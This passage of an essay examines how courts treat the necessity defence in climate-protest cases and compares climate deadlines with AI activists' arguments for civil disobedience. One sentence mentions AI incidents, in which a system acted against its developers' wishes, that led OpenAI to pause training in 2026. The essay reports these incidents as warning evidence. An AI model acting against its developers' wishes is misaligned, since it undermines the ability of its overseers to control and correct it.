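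Counting inaction as an alternative seems absurd if necessity is a way of choosing the lesser evil, because doing nothing does not avert the greater one. It makes more sense in Canadian law, which treats necessity as an excuse for people who had no real choice. The Canadian judge Brian Dickson gave the example in 1984 of a stranded alpinist who breaks into a cabin to stay alive. Nobody could expect the alpinist to stay outside and freeze, whereas a protester can go home, even if that is the wrong thing to do. This reasoning makes the deadline irrelevant, because a protester is physically free to do nothing however little time is left.

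### The outcome of *R. v. Breen*

Howard Breen and Melanie Murray tried to use Dickson's alpinist in their defence. They had joined highway blockades and other protests around Nanaimo, on Vancouver Island, in late 2021 and early 2022. According to The Tyee (2024), a Canadian news site, they wanted media attention for their call for the provincial government to stop the clear-cutting of old-growth forests, which absorb carbon dioxide. They argued that climate change had put everyone in the alpinist's position. "We're all in jeopardy because of climate inaction," Breen told the court.

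The Tyee (2024) reported that Judge Ronald Lamperson was the first judge in Canada to let climate activists present expert testimony in support of a necessity defence. He admitted evidence from scientists and some of Brownlee's evidence on civil disobedience.

On 3 May 2024 Lamperson rejected the defence and convicted Breen and Murray. CTV News' *Judge rejects 'necessity defence' from B.C. climate activists charged in disruptive protests* quotes him as having "no doubt" that climate change is an existential threat to life in Canada and everywhere else. Canadian law requires an imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative and a proportionate response. He found that they had failed at least two of these tests, so they must have failed on imminence, alternatives or both. He also relied on the Court of Appeal's view in 2020 that Canadian law is unlikely ever to excuse civil disobedience.

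The alpinist's situation is not a very good analogy for a highway blockade. Entering the cabin is enough to make him safe, whereas Breen and Murray's protest, like the one in *Schoon*, could reduce the danger only if the government responded. A court could therefore accept the most alarming climate forecast available and still find the causal link between blocking the road and reducing the danger too weak.

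The Flensburg tree-sitter's method was more direct, at least for protecting the trees, since nobody can safely fell a tree with a person in it. But the city had approved the hotel development through its ordinary planning procedure, and opponents had already had a lawful opportunity to object. The appeal court held that people may not override others' rights in order to impose their own views on climate protection when democratic and legal means are available. It therefore overturned the acquittal and sent the case back for a new trial.

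### The democratic reason for refusing

English judges take their reason for refusing this defence from Lord Hoffmann's opinion in *Jones*. He argued that a court judging whether an act was reasonable must consider that it took place in "a functioning state", where people can take legal disputes to the courts and policy disputes to the democratic process. In such a state, a protester's fears cannot justify a crime, however honest or reasonable they are, and the judge should withdraw the issue from the jury.

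Part of the worry is that an excuse for people who blockade a road would also be open to people who sabotage a wind farm. Another part is whether courts are competent to judge government policy. University of Victoria's *Trans Mountain Pipeline ULC v. Mivasair* (2022) explains that the trial court thought the protesters were asking it to assess the general wisdom of the federal government's involvement in the pipeline, and it refused.

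The argument from democracy is weakest against claims about time, because a legislature can function well and still act too late. Hoffmann explained which forum should settle disputes, but he offered no test for how soon it must do so. A narrower rule could send protesters to the legislature unless it plainly cannot act before the harm happens. Judges would then have to estimate when the legislature could act and when the harm would occur, probably with experts on each side, and a politically divided jury might have the final word. Their reluctance to take on this job is reasonable, but it does not show that the protesters had time to wait.

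Democratic politics also offers little to people who have no vote. The Stansted detainees could not have voted out the government before their flight. People who will suffer from emissions in fifty years may be too young to vote now or not yet born. Hoffmann could answer that these people need representatives, but the protesters would say that they were trying to represent them.

Cammiss and colleagues accept that Hoffmann wanted to be generous. He wrote that civil disobedience on conscientious grounds has "a long and honourable history" in Britain, and he described conventions that both sides generally accept. Protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept their punishment. In return, the police and prosecutors show restraint, and magistrates take conscientious motives into account at sentencing. Cammiss and colleagues call this "Hoffmann's Bargain" and think it is a mistake for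 the bargain to exclude the necessity defence. They question whether a non-violent direct activist in Britain could ever succeed with that defence unless a jury or magistrates disregarded the law.

One of their objections is to how the Stansted judges treated motive. In an earlier case, *Valderrama-Vega*, a court had accepted that a person acting under duress may have several motives, as long as one is to avoid death or serious injury. On that principle, the Stansted 15 could oppose the whole deportation system and still have been trying to protect the people on the plane. This seems right, since a lifeguard who wants her rescue to appear in the newspapers can still be trying to save a drowning swimmer.

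Their other main objection is that the courts have merged three defences in English law: necessity, duress of circumstances, and the statutory right to use reasonable force to prevent crime. Duress of circumstances requires an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Necessity does not, and it can cover lesser risks if the response is reasonable and proportionate, as the Court of Appeal had already recognised in a case about separating conjoined twins. When judges use the names interchangeably, they can apply the strictest condition of each defence to all three.

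If judges treated the defences separately, climate activists could avoid the imminence requirement. That would not help them much, because courts are also reluctant to allow necessity where it would let people act on their own instead of using legal processes, or where Parliament has already legislated on the subject. It would help people like the Stansted 15 more, because they could identify the person at risk and show that their action kept that person safe for the night.

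Protesters may also no longer receive the leniency that Hoffmann's bargain promises them. Cammiss and colleagues point out that prosecutors charged the Stansted protesters with a terrorism-related offence that carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, although the police had first arrested them for aggravated trespass and criminal damage. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for planning to block London's orbital motorway. The Court of Appeal later cut the sentence to four years. If courts keep refusing the defence but become less lenient at sentencing, protesters have less reason to accept Hoffmann's terms.

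### *DPP v Dowling*

Ireland came close to adopting the English rule in full. In April 2017 Dan Dowling and Edward Horgan entered a secure area of Shannon Airport and wrote "Danger, danger, do not fly" on a US military aircraft. They were protesting against war rather than climate change, but the case mattered to every kind of activist because Irish courts had said very little about necessity. Horgan told the jury that he was trying to prevent deaths in the Middle East. In January 2023 the jury acquitted both men of criminal damage but convicted them of trespassing with intent to commit an offence.

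Dowling appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jury about necessity. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2025. Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal* reports that the court approved the Stansted ruling and held as a matter of principle that necessity cannot be a defence for direct action. The court also found no "real and pressing danger" or "inescapable necessity" to commit the offence.

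In April 2026, Dowling's barrister argued at the Supreme Court that necessity is part of the wider defence of lawful excuse. Counsel for the Director of Public Prosecutions accepted that the trespass offence could include a "very narrow" defence of necessity, according to The Irish Times' *Peace activist’s trespass at US aircraft in Shannon Airport was to protect* (2026).

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (2026), which intervened to assist the court, argued that Ireland's constitutional rights to expression and assembly can cover peaceful civil disobedience. It also cited *Perinçek v. Switzerland*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment under which courts that convict someone for expression must assess the specific conduct and normally cannot rely only on the general category it falls into. This is a good argument against a rule that excludes all direct action in advance,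 but it was the commission's argument, not the court's decision.

The Supreme Court allowed Dowling's appeal in November 2026. Prosecutors said that he had trespassed in order to commit criminal damage. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, Ms Justice Aileen Donnelly reasoned that damage is criminal only if the person has no lawful excuse for it, so prosecutors could not prove that Dowling had trespassed with a criminal purpose unless they proved he had no such excuse. The jury had heard about lawful excuse for the damage charge but not for the trespass charge. The court ordered no retrial, partly because the offence was minor and Dowling had served his sentence long before.

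Dowling's solicitors think the ruling may affect other prosecutions over direct action at Shannon. It helps Irish protesters where the charge depends on an intention to cause damage, but a win on lawful excuse does not by itself overturn the Court of Appeal's view of necessity. According to Irish Legal News' *Mulholland Law welcomes Supreme Court judgment in Dan Dowling case*, the court explained that an honest belief in a protective purpose is not enough, because the conduct must also be objectively reasonable. An activist who blocks a road or doorway without damaging anything may not be able to use this defence at all.

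### What a verdict says about the science

News reports often say that a court has accepted or rejected "the climate defence", but this can mean very different things. Judges now rarely doubt the science, although Michael Rickert, who barred the defence before Ward's first trial, said of climate change that there was "tremendous controversy over the fact whether it even exists". Lamperson's ruling is more typical, since he accepted the science without reservation and still convicted the defendants. People who cite only his words about an existential threat to support the blockades, or only the verdict as evidence that climate fears are exaggerated, leave out part of the ruling.

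A court may also let a jury decide, as the Washington appeal courts did for Ward and Taylor. Judges at that stage ask only whether a jury could reasonably accept the defence if it believed the defendant's evidence, so neither ruling found that the protester had been right to break the law.

When juries do hear such evidence, they are sometimes sympathetic. In February 2020 a jury in Portland, Oregon, heard a necessity defence from activists who had blocked a railway line serving an oil terminal. The jury could not agree on a verdict, though five of the six jurors reportedly favoured acquittal. As of 2023, according to Allard School of Law, no climate defendant allowed to argue necessity to a jury had won on that basis.

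Some well-known acquittals had other grounds. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had climbed and painted a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station. The activists relied on the defence of lawful excuse, under a statute that lets people damage property to protect other property in immediate need of protection. The climate scientist James Hansen testified about the harm the station's emissions would do.

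In 2021 a London jury acquitted six people who had damaged Shell's headquarters, although the judge had told the jurors that five of the defendants had no defence in law. Because juries do not give reasons, it is unclear why they acquitted. They may have thought that time was running out, or they may just have sympathised more with the defendants than with Shell. A jury acquittal sets no precedent, and a different jury might have convicted them.

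| Case | Deciding element | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Lausanne bank protest | Imminence, and the lack of a particular person at risk | Acquittal reversed; trespass convictions upheld, 2021 |
| Trans Mountain pipeline protest, British Columbia | No imminent threat shown at first; no "air of reality" on appeal | Appeal dismissed, 2020 |
| *R. v. Breen*, British Columbia | At least two of the three tests, so imminence, alternatives or both | Convicted, 2024 |
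| Flensburg tree occupation | Lawful procedures available | Acquittal reversed and new trial ordered, 2023 |
| Tim DeChristopher, Utah | Lawful alternatives | Convicted; two-year sentence, 2011 |
| *State v. Ward*, Washington | Lawful efforts tried without success | Conviction reversed and new trial ordered, 2019 |
| George Taylor's rail blockade, Washington | Lawful efforts tried without success | Allowed to put necessity to a jury, 2021 |
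| *R v Jones*, England | Democratic and legal alternatives | Appeals dismissed, 2006 |
| Stansted 15, England | Political motive and conventional alternatives | Necessity refused; convictions quashed on another ground, 2021 |
| *DPP v Dowling*, Ireland | Lawful excuse | Appeal allowed with no retrial, 2026 |

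## What scholars have said about climate deadlines, and what carries over to AI

Scholars have examined where climate activists got their deadline, which the courts seldom did because they could reject the necessity defence without doing so. Some scholars who take climate change very seriously think setting a deadline was a mistake.

### How an emissions path became a deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a special report on 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. Two of its main findings, summarised in the IPCC's *Headline Statements*, mention 2030, but neither describes a catastrophe in that year. The first is that the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. The second is that in modelled pathways that exceed 1.5°C only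 slightly or not at all, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In most pathways that stay below 2°C, emissions fall by only about 25% by 2030.

The Guardian's headline that day, over an article by Watts (2018), was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The number is right when counting to the earliest year in the range, or to the first checkpoint in one set of pathways. But the headline leaves out that the pathways show what emissions would have to do if the world wanted to stay near 1.5°C. How much warming to accept is partly a political choice.

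Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, warned against the slogan in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). It could mean that climate chaos starts after twelve years, or that people have twelve years to prevent it, and Allen thinks both readings mislead. His best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040. It might come by 2030, but another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike from school. The second reading suggests there is time to spare, but the pathways for limiting warming to 1.5°C need cuts to begin at once, and even then their chance of success is between one in two and two in three. Missing the 2030 figure would leave more carbon dioxide for somebody to remove later, but it would not mean that the effort had failed.

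Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the deadline back to 1992, when governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Over the next two decades, scientists and officials turned "dangerous" into a temperature limit, first 2°C and later 1.5°C. Peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted, so researchers could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives a number of years. For example, a hypothetical budget of 480 billion tonnes would last twelve years at 40 billion tonnes a year, and twenty-four years at half that rate. Each conversion is reasonable, but a countdown clock shows only the years left and hides the political choice of a temperature limit.

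Like journalists and activists, prominent climate figures have set deadlines. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recalls a 2017 Nature essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", in which seven such figures warned that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Three years after that date, in *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, Lee, Calvin and colleagues wrote that there was still "a rapidly closing window of opportunity" to secure a liveable future. They expressed very high confidence in this but gave no date on which the window would close.

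Extinction Rebellion, a British group that launched soon after the 2018 report, justified breaking the law on the grounds that climate change was an emergency. In *Taking Political Time*, Hayes and MacGregor (2023) contrast the group's sense of time with "democratic time", the slow, open-ended negotiation between interests. On the group's view, citizens in an emergency cannot wait for that negotiation to finish. In April 2019 the group disrupted parts of central London for almost two weeks, and police made over a thousand arrests. Within weeks the UK Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and by the end of July more than half of Britain's 408 principal local authorities had done the same, according to an essay from Verso Books. The essay adds that declaring an emergency is much easier than making the changes the declaration calls for.

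Germany's Last Generation took its name from its members' belief that they were the last people able to prevent climate collapse, as Bitschnau explains in *Wenn nicht nur die Erde erhitzt*. The sociologist Dieter Rucht writes in *Die Letzte Generation* (2023) that the group began with a hunger strike in August 2021, shortly before a federal election. When the government ignored an ultimatum that ran out at the end of the year, members started gluing themselves to roads, and Berlin police counted 46 blockades in about three weeks. The activists said they had exhausted elections, information campaigns and petitions. Henning Jeschke, one of the hunger strikers, said there was no time for a slow transformation.

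But Last Generation's concrete demands were modest. It wanted a law against food waste, and later a motorway speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour and a cheap public transport ticket. A parliament can pass a speed limit in a few months, so the group could hardly argue that the legislative procedure was too slow. Its real complaint was that politicians would not act, however much time they had.

### When a deadline passes

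Asayama and colleagues predicted two problems with climate deadlines. First, policymakers who cannot meet a deadline may extend it. They can let the temperature overshoot the limit and promise to bring it back down, or they can use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide keeps building up. Both approaches require removing carbon dioxide on a huge scale later. Second, people stop listening when the predicted disaster does not arrive on schedule, and climate science loses credibility along with the deadline slogan.

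The first prediction has held up so far. A 2026 feature in Nature Climate Change, *The hard road back from overshoot*, describes temperatures moving beyond 1.5°C and discussion turning to how the world might bring them back down. Such discussion need not be cynical. Lee and colleagues agree that warming could gradually be reversed if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted, though some of the damage done in the meantime would be irreversible.

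There is much less evidence on whether missed deadlines have made people less likely to believe or support the movement. Last Generation comes closest to a test case. In late 2024 its co-founder Carla Hinrichs announced that the group would drop its name. "We were the last generation before the tipping points," she said, meaning thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change in ways that are hard to reverse. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German Last Generation climate activist group drops name*, she added that the group could no longer be sure this was true. She meant that the group might already be too late, not that the alarm had been false.

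The group dissolved early in 2025, but its deadline was at most part of the reason. The Ecologist's *After the 'Last Generation'*, by a student who interviewed members, reports that the police learned to predict the blockades and the media lost interest. Prosecutions failed to produce the public sympathy activists had counted on, and the rise of the far right drew attention elsewhere. One founder said the group "was never designed to last four years". Kalia (2026), in *An Update on the Letzte Generation*, writes that after week-long heatwaves across much of Europe, social media users called for the activists to come back. These few posts are weak evidence that people may respond to heat they can feel even after a deadline has lost its force.

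Extinction Rebellion lost momentum well before 2030. Hayes and MacGregor counted between 3,000 and 4,000 people on the first day of its fifth large London action, in April 2022, and there were 39 arrests over the whole event. The pandemic had intervened, so one cannot blame the deadline for this either. Still, a group that mobilises people by telling them to act now has to explain why they should still be acting three years later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless sees climate activism as a whole intensifying, along with the backlash against it, although the radical part of the movement is much smaller than the headlines suggest.

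AI protesters are more vulnerable to a false alarm than climate activists, because everyone will be able to see that it was false, whereas nobody can name the day a climate deadline passed. If a protester tells reporters that AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, they will ask her about it soon afterward. Stop AI says that being wrong about short timelines would be fine. That ignores the risk that people may not believe the next warning, which matters a great deal if the danger is real but comes later than predicted.

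The worry about extending deadlines applies differently to AI because protesters want to extend the deadline, since a pause in development would delay dangerous AI. But the delay could be temporary here too. If researchers and governments did not use the pause to make AI safer or agree on lasting rules, companies could resume where they had stopped, perhaps with better chips.

### What an emergency seems to permit

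Convincing people that there is an emergency doesn't tell them how to respond. Asayama and colleagues warn that others can use emergency rhetoric to justify solar geoengineering or more authoritarian government. Few of the teenagers striking from school intended either. The same could happen with AI. A government that accepted the protesters' warnings might ban dangerous research, or it might take over the leading laboratory and race to develop the technology first.

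The political theorist William Scheuerman focuses more on how activists use the idea. *Political disobedience and the climate emergency* (2022) distinguishes two approaches that can look the same because both may involve blockades, occupations and some property damage. The predominant one is conventional non-violent civil disobedience. Scheuerman sees many strengths in it but thinks its proponents sometimes misuse recent political science. Activists who take the other approach aim to block and disrupt the fossil fuel economy, mainly by sabotage. They care less about changing public opinion and have largely given up on meaningful political reform.

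Both approaches appeal to a climate emergency, and Scheuerman sees the second as a vivid warning of where the idea can lead. He accepts that global warming is a momentous threat, but he fears that talk of emergency enables political avant-gardism, in which a small group that believes it sees further than everyone else acts on everyone's behalf, and potentially authoritarianism.

Extinction Rebellion and Last Generation can partly answer the charge of avant-gardism, because both asked for a citizens' assembly chosen by lot. People who want to seize power don't usually propose giving it to randomly chosen citizens. But Last Generation also wanted the government to promise to carry out the assembly's decisions, which would leave elected politicians little to decide. Stop AI is more open to the charge, since it has already decided what the outcome should be.

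Scheuerman's complaint about political science also applies to Stop AI's use of Chenoweth's 3.5% threshold. Rucht thinks Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's much-cited study of civil resistance has methodological flaws.

The best-known case for sabotage comes from Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology. According to Robeyns (2022) in *What to do about climate change (3)*, Malm thinks the climate movement is wrong to commit to strict non-violence, because the crisis gets worse every year while the movement keeps using tactics that have not worked, or not well enough. This argument applies Brownlee's idea of relative futility to civil disobedience itself, so that if blocking roads is too slow, protesters may damage pipelines. One of the groups that succeeded Last Generation lets down the tyres of SUVs.

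Scheuerman, in *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline*, accuses Malm of giving an exaggerated and unfair picture of non-violent protest. Rucht objects that defenders of sabotage, who hope a militant wing will win concessions for the moderates, cite the cases where this happened but leave out those where the public came to identify the whole movement with its militants. Some philosophers accept climate civil disobedience but reject going further. Justice Everywhere's *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?* defends the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's protests, but argues that most uncivil resistance is unjustified.

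The philosopher Rupert Read, who was active in Extinction Rebellion, shared Malm's disappointment but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Emergency action*, Read writes that the group had transformed climate awareness in Britain but had not changed policy, and perhaps never would. He proposed a much larger and more moderate movement. Malm and Read agree that time is short and that blockades have not been enough, so their disagreement must be about what works.

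Desmonda Lawrence, another philosopher, defends the blockades themselves in *Climate Emergency and the Case for Civil Disobedience* (2019). She admits that the protesters cannot be certain their tactics will work, but says they know that legal protest can no longer work quickly enough. Because she thinks the stakes are very high and inaction would do far more harm than disruption, she finds it easy to conclude that civil disobedience is justified.

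Lawrence finds it harder to show that anybody has a duty to take part. A moral duty that binds one person should bind everyone in the same position, and she is reluctant to demand that other people risk arrest. She suggests that the responsibility may belong to people collectively, with each person free to decide, and leaves the details open.

An AI protester could borrow most of this, but not the claim to *know* that lawful protest is too slow. Lawrence can base that claim on decades of warnings that governments failed to heed. She also relies on the complaint that Australia's government was misleading voters about the climate while under the influence of the fossil fuel lobby. If that was true, disobedience might have been justified even without a deadline.

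Allen would stop treating climate change as an emergency. He calls it "a festering injustice" and points out that nobody ended slavery by setting a date for a tolerable number of slaves. He would instead count what each year's emissions cost. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year that today's teenagers may have to clean up, which would cost £8 trillion at £200 a tonne. This gives people an equally good reason to act every year, without relying on a deadline that could prove wrong. AI protesters cannot easily make the same argument, because nobody can put a yearly price on a danger whose size is disputed.

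### Five differences between climate and AI

Experts agree far more about how climate change causes harm than about how AI would. The IPCC calls it unequivocal that human activities have warmed the planet, and governments approve the wording of its summaries line by line. No comparable consensus exists on how an AI system would come to kill everyone. Experts disagree about whether such a system would pursue dangerous aims, and about whether people could stop it if it did. This disagreement makes the AI argument weaker than the climate one, probably by more than any other difference between them. The gap is narrower on the specific claim protesters need, which is that there is a deadline. Climate experts disagree about that too, and Allen and Asayama's team both reject the twelve-year deadline while accepting all the physics of warming.

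Climate change is also doing measurable harm already. Sea level rose by about 20 centimetres between 1901 and 2018, and extreme heat has killed people in every region. Between 2010 and 2020, death rates from floods, droughts and storms were fifteen times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in the least vulnerable ones. A deadly heatwave is a smaller example of what climate activists are trying to prevent. The lost jobs and suicides that AI protesters point to are different harms from extinction, and could be serious without making it any more likely. Their closest equivalent to a heatwave is an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes, as in the incidents that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026. Those incidents are warnings that provide evidence about how a catastrophe could happen, but they are not smaller examples of one, so the AI argument is weaker here too. A protester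 may reply that a sudden danger would do little damage beforehand. That is true, but we would also expect to see little damage if the danger did not exist.

The argument is stronger for AI than for the climate, because a late climate law would still prevent some of the harm. Suppose that a law arrives five years too late. On Allen's figures, five more years of emissions would cost £40 trillion, but a climate law would still prevent emissions from the sixth year on. A law on AI would be useless if AI had already killed everyone. Brownlee's burning house therefore resembles AI, as Stop AI describes it, more than it resembles the climate.

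The climate also has thresholds, so the contrast is not absolute. Von Brackel and Staud (2025), in *Klima vor dem Kollaps?*, cite research which found that warming above 1.5°C could trigger several tipping points. A threshold helps the AI protester's case only if it is real and could be reached in the next few years. If the harm from AI is gradual, for instance through lost jobs and concentrated power, she is in much the same position as a climate activist, but she has less evidence.

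Climate activists have a much longer record of lawful effort than AI activists. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and agreed a climate convention in 1992. They held their first conference under it in Berlin in 1995, failed in Copenhagen in 2009, and reached the Paris Agreement in 2015. Organisers of a one-day protest in September 2019 claimed 1.4 million participants in Germany alone. Campaigners often won what they asked for on paper, yet the world's greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990. This is stronger evidence that lawful means are futile than an ignored petition would be. It is not conclusive, since emissions grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the decade before.

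AI protesters have a weaker argument here, because they have campaigned for just a few years and Congress has only recently begun to take the subject seriously. If their forecasts are right, they will never have time to build a thirty-year record of lawful campaigning, and it would be unfair to demand one. They would still need to have made some lawful attempts before turning to civil disobedience.

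Imprecise dates also weaken the AI argument more than the climate one, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. The IPCC's range for reaching 1.5°C was 22 years wide, about as wide as the gap between leading AI forecasts. But climate scientists were estimating when warming would reach a set level, using a trend they could measure, whereas AI forecasters disagree about what event they are predicting, and some have moved their dates by years in both directions within eighteen months. Imprecision also matters less to the climate argument because nothing sudden happens at 1.5°C.

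Four of the five differences weaken the AI argument, but counting them is a poor way to judge it, partly because they affect one another. The threshold is the AI protester's best point, but it also depends most on expert agreement, which she lacks. The record is short partly because of the speed she is warning about.

Whether climate or AI protesters have the stronger last-resort case depends on the reading of the requirement. Someone who holds the sequential reading, on which protesters must try lawful means first, should find the climate case stronger almost regardless of new AI forecasts. On the comparative reading, which asks only whether any lawful means would work in time, the AI case could be stronger, but only for someone who already accepts both the short forecast and the sudden threshold.

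If Congress spends 2027 debating its AI bills and passes none of them, AI protesters will have stronger evidence that lawful means have failed. Experts would probably take longer to agree on how AI might cause extinction, and if the shortest forecasts are right, they would agree too late to help the protesters.
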